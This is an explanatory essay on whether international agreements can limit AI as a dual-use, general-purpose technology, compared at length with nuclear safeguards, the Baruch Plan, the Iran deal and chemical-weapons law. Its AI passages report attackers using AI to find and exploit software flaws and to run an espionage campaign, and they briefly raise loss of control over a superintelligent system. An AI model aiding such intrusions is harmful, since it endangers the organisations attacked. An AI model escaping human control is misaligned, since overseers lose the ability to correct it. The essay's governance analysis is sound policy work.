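# Can agreed limits govern AI as a dual-use, general-purpose technology?

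## What dual-use and general-purpose mean, and why they lead to calls for agreed limits

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military ends or, in a looser sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals and rockets are familiar examples, and since 1945 governments have tried many ways of preserving the uses they want while limiting the others. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same problem across far more of the economy. A model that summarises contracts can also write fraudulent emails or help military staff sort targets. Some people conclude that states should agree on limits within which AI development counts as safe, and share some of the laboratories, computing power and testing capacity involved. Others think the idea is hopeless or harmful, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is.

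### The two terms

Official definitions of "dual-use" vary. The best-known, from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty countries, covers goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that an American rule on pathogen research is much broader, covering any work that might affect public health, crops, the environment or national security. AI does not fit easily into either scheme. The Wassenaar controls on software exclude whatever is generally available to the public, and anyone can open an AI chatbot in a browser.

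"General-purpose technology" is a term from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, used it for the few technologies that seem to drive whole eras of growth, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. They gave such technologies three features:

- pervasiveness: many sectors use the technology as an input;
- an inherent potential for technical improvement;
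- "innovational complementarities": when the technology improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive too.

A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. A long-range rocket, for example, can carry a satellite or a warhead but has few other uses. General-purpose technologies are harder to limit because of the three features. They are pervasive, so any rule affects a great many harmless users. They improve steadily, so a limit set today may be wrong in two years. They also contribute to progress in other fields, so limiting them holds back some work in areas such as medicine or engineering.

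Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company Anthropic disclosed on 7 April 2026, shows how little can separate a good use from a bad one. *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise, reports that the model, working on its own, found thousands of serious flaws in software, some of them decades old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). A software maker who learns of such a flaw can repair it, but an intruder who learns of it first can use it to break in. Because the search is the same in both cases, Anthropic tried to prevent misuse by giving the model to a selected group of defenders first. Other developers' tools have since been used for both defence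 and attack. In a single week of 2026, the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that a Microsoft system had found 16 new flaws in Windows networking code, and that Google's threat analysts had caught attackers using an AI model to discover and exploit a flaw.

### How developers train a model

Many proposed limits apply to the training of AI models. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and, after each batch of predictions, adjust the weights to make the text that actually followed more probable. If the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its error on that piece is −ln *p*. The error is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is 1/2, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The average error is called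 the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Recent models get much of their ability to carry out long tasks from this stage, so tests at the end of pretraining can't establish what the finished model can do.

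Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight for each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators focus on compute because it is the only tangible ingredient. The Centre for Future Generations observes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability at a given time, have needed the largest runs. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

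### The argument for agreed limits

The case for limits runs roughly as follows.

1. One AI system has many uses, and nobody can remove the dangerous ones without losing valuable ones. Critics of limits mostly accept this.
2. The harms cross borders, so a state cannot protect itself by regulating only at home. Critics dispute this for some kinds of harm.
3. Competition punishes whoever holds back alone. Critics dispute this one most.
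4. States should therefore set limits together and check that the others keep them. Many who accept the premises doubt that such checking, called verification, is possible.
5. They should also pool resources, so that a state which accepts the limits still gets the benefits and has less reason to build its own system in secret. Critics answer that pooling spreads the dangerous knowledge.

Few dispute that AI has both beneficial and harmful uses. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called AI "omni-use" and said that the difficulty of separating acceptable from unacceptable applications was an obstacle to arms control. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose most limits on development, give the example of email fraud in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An attacker uses a model to scan social media, pick out likely victims and write persuasive messages. None of these tasks is malicious by itself,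 and a model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine from the request whether it is for marketing or theft.

The same two authors doubt that the harms generally cross borders. They argue that accidents from careless adoption of AI happen mainly in the careless country, as accidents at nuclear power stations do, so governments have no strong reason to compete by relaxing their rules. That seems right for accidents, but they explicitly set aside military AI and treat deliberate misuse separately, and those are the harms that most concern advocates of international limits. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to run 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded.

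*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses game theory to examine how competition affects restraint. It models AI development as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If each developer gains by pressing on whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back, then the only equilibrium is for everyone to press on. Dasdan had the proofs checked by computer, so the mathematics is reliable, but whether real governments face those payoffs is an empirical question.

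*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that they do not for the most extreme systems. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military. A race to build it would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country, so each state would rather hold back if the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the paper's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. Verification could therefore be quite unreliable and still be good enough.

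The outcome depends heavily on the payoff of 2. A government that thinks it can win the race and keep control of the result would replace the 2 with a number above 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. So the disagreement about competition is largely about how dangerous winning would be, and there is limited evidence on that.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three forms that international governance could take: a regime like the one for nuclear weapons, which restricts who may have the technology and sets norms for its use; verified limits on development; and an international monopoly. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which suggests that verified limits would be hard to achieve. A monopoly would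 need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. They thought it too soon to say which of the three was most feasible.

### Three rival answers

Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate uses of AI and invest in what they call resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This means better filters and browsers to guard against email fraud, and screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attack. They reject "nonproliferation", their word for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, as unenforceable and brittle. Restating their case after Mythos Preview, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear controls depend on a bottleneck that is hard to get around, enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and rival states can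 match frontier capabilities within months. They add that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, in the open, and have mostly helped defenders.

That history is encouraging, but they acknowledge that the transitions were rough and that AI may upset the balance again for a time. They have little objection to testing models before release, since it could give defenders a head start. Their biggest concession, in the earlier essay, is that some measures that build resilience, such as releasing open models, would make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever arrived. A reply titled *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's gradual effects don't show that it resembles earlier technologies.

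A narrower option is to agree on limits for only a few extreme dangers. *The Manhattan Trap* proposes a treaty covering only the development of superintelligence, arguing that a treaty covering all AI development is infeasible. Autonomous drones, automated cyberwarfare and systems able to design new bioweapons could each have a separate agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any agreement. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over its inputs: chips, factories, talent and energy. They expect that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would hold American firms to it. They therefore want the United States to deny its adversaries those inputs and develop AI as fast as it can, to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", meaning a lead large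 enough to prevail at any level of a conflict. They also call the pooling of nuclear expertise a discouraging precedent, because expertise shared under the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s sometimes reached weapons programmes.

They cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs could last five to ten years, but they also describe chip smuggling, Chinese customers renting restricted chips through cloud services, and a Chinese open-weight model that they believe was trained on the outputs of Western models. (They disclose that an AI model wrote most of the part of their paper describing these events.) If copying is that easy, a monopoly on chips delays rivals for less time than the monopoly lasts. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if spies can steal the leader's work, rivals will keep pace, and if they cannot, rivals may attack before the leader finishes.

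### Detecting cheating without exposing secrets

This leaves open whether states could verify an agreement on AI if they wanted one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer the most developed theory of this problem in *Dual Use Deception*. They observe that nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have limited many weapons. In their theory, whether states can agree on limits depends on how a technology affects the information inspectors need and the information inspections reveal.

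Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether the military and civilian versions are developed differently, where and how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe built this idea on the economics of general-purpose technologies. When uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors must see more to rule out cheating. If the technology is also widely used, each inspection exposes more information unrelated to the agreement, such as weak points in other weapons or a manufacturer's trade secrets. Together, distinguishability and integration give four possible situations.

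| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles. Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Secrets at risk, cheating easy to spot. Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Cheating hard to spot, few secrets at risk. Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | The "dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

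How easily a technology can be limited may change as its civilian and military uses become more or less distinct. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for inspections on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the first treaties limiting such missiles followed. Satellites became harder to limit. Once spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, they could also dock to sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked that a ban on anti-satellite weapons cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed. A 1984 American report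 to Congress gave both reasons that the theory predicts, that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of the periods strongly support the theory. That count deserves some caution because they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Their cases do not include AI or technologies that only enable weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, which general-purpose AI closely resembles. Their verdict on AI is therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, with "insurmountable challenges" for control, because any sign of military purpose would be hidden in the code and states would fear that access to the code would reveal too much about everything else they run on it. They suggest that states manage behaviour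 instead of capabilities, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done.

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts this verdict for AI in general but argues that superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. The exception holds only if developers don't learn to spread the training run over many sites or make it much smaller, a condition the paper states in a footnote.

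Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology. A cluster is easier to monitor because it is a visible industrial plant with a brittle supply chain. But it may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once, and an inspector checking the size of one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Daley worries that the problems reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which renew the fear of spying. Better analysis software does not necessarily help, since it also extracts more secrets from the same data. When Washington wanted seven inspections a year for a nuclear test ban in 1963 and Moscow offered three, both numbers were political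 judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results from seismology.

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI that would detect harm before it occurs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that nuclear inspectors have worked without seeing much of the valuable nuclear research, whereas checks on AI may need some access to source code, chips or models.

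### What an agreement could measure

Every agreement of this kind needs a parameter, which is a measurable quantity or stated rule that separates permitted from restricted activity. The parameter is usually a proxy, something easier to observe than the danger itself. A satellite can spot a data centre, but a data centre is several steps away from a cyberattack. A test of a model's hacking skill is much closer to the danger, but it requires access to the model. A proxy can also become a less reliable indicator of the danger as the technology changes. Daley regards training compute as a defensible measure only for the near term, partly because developers can now add abilities to a finished model without a new training run, by letting it calculate for longer on each question.

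States, companies and researchers have used or proposed six kinds of parameter:

- quantity of material, such as kilograms of plutonium;
- purpose, where the same substance is lawful for making medicine and unlawful for making a weapon;
- hardware performance, such as the speed of a computer or chip;
- training compute, in FLOP;
- tested capability, meaning what a model manages to do in trials;
- a measurement of the model itself, such as its pretraining loss.

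## Nuclear energy: from shared ownership to counting material

Quantity of material is the oldest parameter on that list, and governments settled on it only after a more ambitious plan failed. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of a public power authority; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory; and three industrial executives. They set out their plan that March in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

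A simple atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise that share by removing the heavier uranium-238. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the used fuel. A civilian power industry may also use enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants, so producing electricity and making a bomb share most of their steps.

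### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but gave up. An inspector who finds an enrichment plant running has learnt almost nothing, because what matters is its owners' intentions. One plant of the type then in use would have needed an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have had to check people as well as meters and track where scientists, and probably even students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, since nobody can look for a device whose principle they have never heard of. Suspicion would also reinforce itself, because a government that expects its neighbours to cheat has a good reason to start its own secret programme.

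The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines, and that it alone should enrich uranium, make plutonium and study atomic explosives. If a country opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, a "red light" in the consultants' phrase, so nobody would have to judge the country's intentions. The scheme relied on the fact that only uranium can start a chain reaction on a useful scale, and that thorium, the other possible raw material, is useless without it. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead.

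The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything, because a complete monopoly would cause resentment and lose support. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, calls an activity dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stands or after "subtle alterations". Those problems were getting raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives were therefore dangerous, while radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors were safe. Large power reactors also counted as safe, though only just, provided that they burned "denatured" fuel and were supervised. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one such reactor would need two or three years to make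 a few bombs.

Only the Authority's own plants, the dangerous part of the industry, could make fuel for the safe reactors. Those plants would also generate about as much power as the safe reactors, so about half of the world's atomic power would have stayed in international hands.

Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. It meant mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry could not remove. The public took this for a guarantee, and twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project had to correct them in a State Department press release of 9 April 1946. They wrote that building plants to remove the added isotope would take one to three years, but that nobody should count on even one year's delay if a country already had such plants in secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) goes further and calls denaturing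 technically impossible. That is right in practice for plutonium but seems too strong for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238 is useless for a bomb until somebody enriches it again. Inspectors still draw a line at 20 per cent uranium-235 for roughly that reason.

The consultants expected to be wrong about some of this. They wrote that the line between dangerous and safe "will not stay fixed". They noted, for instance, that enrichment plants were enormous and probably always would be, but that no law of nature required it. An agency that could not redraw the line would not deserve confidence, they wrote, and this was one of their reasons for giving the Authority laboratories as well as inspectors.

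### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and the distinction between dangerous and safe activities, but his speech (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946, Atomic Archive) put punishment "at the very heart" of the scheme. Penalties were to be swift and certain, and none of the five great powers could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator. His reason was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the consultants had recommended.

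Zaidi and Dafoe describe two other changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he made a survey of uranium deposits the first step. The survey would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States had given up anything comparable, so the United States could then have withdrawn while losing little. The dispute over the veto probably had no practical importance, because war was the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement, whatever the voting rule.

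The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament before controls. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time, and it wanted controls in place before it gave them up. Each side's plan would have left the other exposed until the second step was complete.

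The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files which show that the Soviet position was more complicated than the simple refusal of inspection usually reported. A Soviet scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. The offer is hard to take at face value, though, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and his foreign minister, Molotov, publicly condemned the American plan as a way to preserve a monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

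In late December 1946, the UN commission voted ten to none for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not secure the plan's adoption, because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949.

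Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with a better negotiator, a milder clause on punishment, or at a time of less suspicion. If so, we can learn little from its defeat about whether international ownership could work, because nobody tried it. The defeat does suggest that a state that is behind but believes it can catch up will not agree to an arrangement that keeps it behind.

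### The exchange that replaced ownership

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much looser arrangement called Atoms for Peace. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would distribute it for power, farming and medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It promoted civilian uses and increasingly checked on them, but it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described.

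The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this into a general exchange. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. All the others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and to help in obtaining it. National governments would run the dangerous plants, and international inspectors would check their records of nuclear material. The consultants of 1946 had unanimously declared this arrangement hopeless.

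It has done better than they predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves, since many states that could have built a bomb had an American or Soviet security guarantee, or decided that a bomb was not worth the money. The exchange also had the drawback that Dodge and Hochberg complain of. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

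The IAEA applied safeguards, its term for these checks, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The coverage is uneven. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection only of particular items, and the five recognised weapon states volunteer selected facilities. For the first twenty years inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol, which lets inspectors also look for undeclared material in states that choose to adopt it.

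### Turning danger into kilograms

The legal aim of safeguards is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A group of technical advisers proposed figures for "timely" and "significant" in 1977. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022 defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for what a bomb-maker would lose in processing. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into finished bomb components. The detection goals in the last column below come from an earlier edition of the glossary, as cited in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005). They apply to a state until the agency is satisfied that it is hiding nothing.

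| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235), as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same materials as oxides or other fresh compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | three months |
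| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

Inspectors check nuclear material by bookkeeping. They start with the stock at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they find at the end. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has touched the material in between, and laboratory tests on samples show whether it matches its label.

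Critics have attacked nearly every number in the table. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut to about an eighth. His group estimated that an unskilled designer could produce a Nagasaki-sized explosion of 20 kilotons with 6 kg of plutonium, that a highly skilled one could do it with 3 kg, and that a one-kiloton weapon might need only 1 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for its own purposes. But Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that lowering the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. So member states treat the figure as a political matter, and the provisional guidelines of 1977 are still in force.

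A different complaint concerns the time limits. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in ten days, yet inspectors aim to notice missing material within a month. The ten-day figure is realistic, since Cochran calculates that Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that even perfect detection would leave too little time for the IAEA to write its report and for diplomats to act on it. If he is right, safeguards cannot detect a determined state's actions in time to stop it, though they can still deter a state that would rather not get caught.

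Bookkeeping is also less effective at very large plants. Suppose a small reprocessing plant handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which 1 per cent, or 800 kg, is plutonium. If its operators can account for the plutonium only to within 1 per cent, as much as 8 kg a year, one significant quantity, could go missing within the measurement error. A commercial plant ten times the size could lose the same amount roughly every month.

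Then enrichment technology changed, as the consultants had warned it might. The plants of 1946 used so much electricity that they were hard to hide. A modern centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year needs about 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts, according to figures Cochran quotes. Since 1995 inspectors have wiped surfaces in declared plants and analysed the dust. This shows very precisely whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the permitted level, but it is much less help with undeclared plants.

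Still, the significant quantity has held up better than most of the limits in later sections, because the physics is fixed and skill changes the amount of plutonium in a bomb by only a factor of two or three.

### Iran: a limit measured in time

The 2015 agreement with Iran shows how negotiators can combine several such numbers to guard against a single danger. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an outline in April, which the White House published as "Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action", and completed the deal in July. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it, as uranium hexafluoride gas. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type. It also agreed to rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium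 for weapons.

All the uranium limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to make one. American officials estimated this at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year.

A little arithmetic shows how the limits add up to a year. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. For each kilogram of product the effort is

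W = V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

Here p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed, and T and F are the kilograms of waste and feed for each kilogram of product. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, enriching natural uranium to make a kilogram of 90 per cent product takes about 193 units. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so it requires 27.8 kg of that product, which takes about 5,400 units to make. Iran's old centrifuges each did perhaps 0.9 units of work a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed about fourteen months. Starting from the permitted stock of enriched uranium would have saved some 940 units, cutting the time to just under twelve months.

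The formula also explains why the limit on the stock mattered so much. Enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes nearly three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Before the deal, Iran had several tonnes of such uranium and about 10,000 centrifuges running, so it could have done the remaining quarter in about two months. At 60 per cent, about 99 per cent of the work is done, and a plant of the size the deal allowed could finish the rest in less than a week.

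Breakout time is a narrow proxy. It leaves out the time needed to build the bomb itself, and it covers only the plants that inspectors know about. To make a secret plant harder to supply, the deal also let the IAEA monitor Iran's uranium mills and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Critics disliked the deal's expiry dates most. President Obama conceded that after about thirteen years, with better centrifuges, breakout time could shrink almost to zero.

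The deal did not last long enough to test that objection. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for roughly another year, then exceeded those on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019, and began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared that the deal no longer bound it.

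Inspection has since largely stopped. Murphy (2026) reports that by 19 November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed facilities since the strikes (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). A second war broke out on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In the latest quarter, inspectors got into only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026). The bombed sites have now gone about seventeen months without inspection, while the goal Cochran quotes for highly enriched uranium was detection within a month.

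Both the IAEA and Iran have a case. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told the Security Council that Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran answers that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Its ambassador said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). A government that fears another attack does have a reason to conceal where its uranium is, and no choice of parameter can fix that. Inspectors could measure the quantities set in the 2015 deal, and the deal failed because one party left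 it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who want international limits on AI often cite this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and finds that they readily list the differences between the two technologies. States controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas companies lead in AI. AI changes faster than institutions do. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear to everybody, but there is no comparable agreement about AI's dangers. The difference in users may matter most in practice. Nuclear safeguards burden power companies, laboratories and some hospitals, while a limit on general-purpose AI could affect billions of people who use the same software for ordinary work.

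Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a country can retaliate after any first strike, more warheads add little, so it can accept a limit on them without losing much. But they see no obvious level at which more AI stops being useful.

Nuclear accounting is also hard to apply to AI because model weights, unlike nuclear material, can be copied. If 8 kg of plutonium leave a plant, the plant is 8 kg short, and a careful inspector has some chance of noticing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show a loss.

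Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. It gives analysts a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them see what fails, and makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, since serious officials once considered handing the bomb to an international body. This is a fair defence of reading the history but a weaker one of copying the institutions, which Hatz doesn't claim to defend. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress how badly the model fits. The review also cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep newcomers out. They doubt that a similar basis for an agreement on AI exists yet.

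Supporters of limits have a good answer on scarcity, however. The advanced chips that frontier training depends on are physical objects, and few companies can make them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose to follow them from the factory to the data centre with a global registry, a record of each change of owner and identity checks on buyers, and they cite nuclear safeguards as a model. This puts back what software lacks. A chip cannot be in two places, so a missing one leaves a gap in the books. The 2023 study of nuclear verification and AI treaties, which the previous section mentioned, likewise concluded that AI might become about as checkable as nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on hardware. (A later section takes up a draft treaty built on chip tracking.)

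Controlling AI chips has limits that its supporters mostly accept. Chips do not give off radiation, so a hidden store is harder to find than hidden plutonium. They do harm only through what people run on them, and counting them does not show whether a data centre is serving office software or training a dangerous model. Once developers release a model's weights, it is too late to control the model through the chips that trained it, and Hatz notes that this risk has no close nuclear parallel.

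The amount of computing power that counts as significant would also keep falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold out of date, and want a panel of experts to revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do. The consultants of 1946 asked for much the same thing. The IAEA has never had to revise its 8-kilogram threshold, and has found even the suggestion of doing so politically awkward.

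## Chemicals and pathogens: prohibiting purposes instead of substances

Negotiators dealt with chemical and biological weapons by banning purposes instead of substances. Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of bomb materials because there are only a few. Poisons are far more numerous, and many are in everyday use. Chlorine, which the German army used to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915, also disinfects drinking water, so nobody could ban it. But a treaty that banned only the chemicals with no other use would let an army fill its shells with the rest, and chemists could invent new ones that were not on the list. Dangerous germs are also hard to ban because laboratories need them to develop vaccines.

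### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes the idea more explicit. It defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

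The permitted purposes are industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection, such as testing gas masks; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. So police may use tear gas on a riot, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Manufacturers can keep selling chlorine. The ban covers a new poison as soon as someone makes it, because the definition includes any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or injure through its action on living things, whatever its origin.

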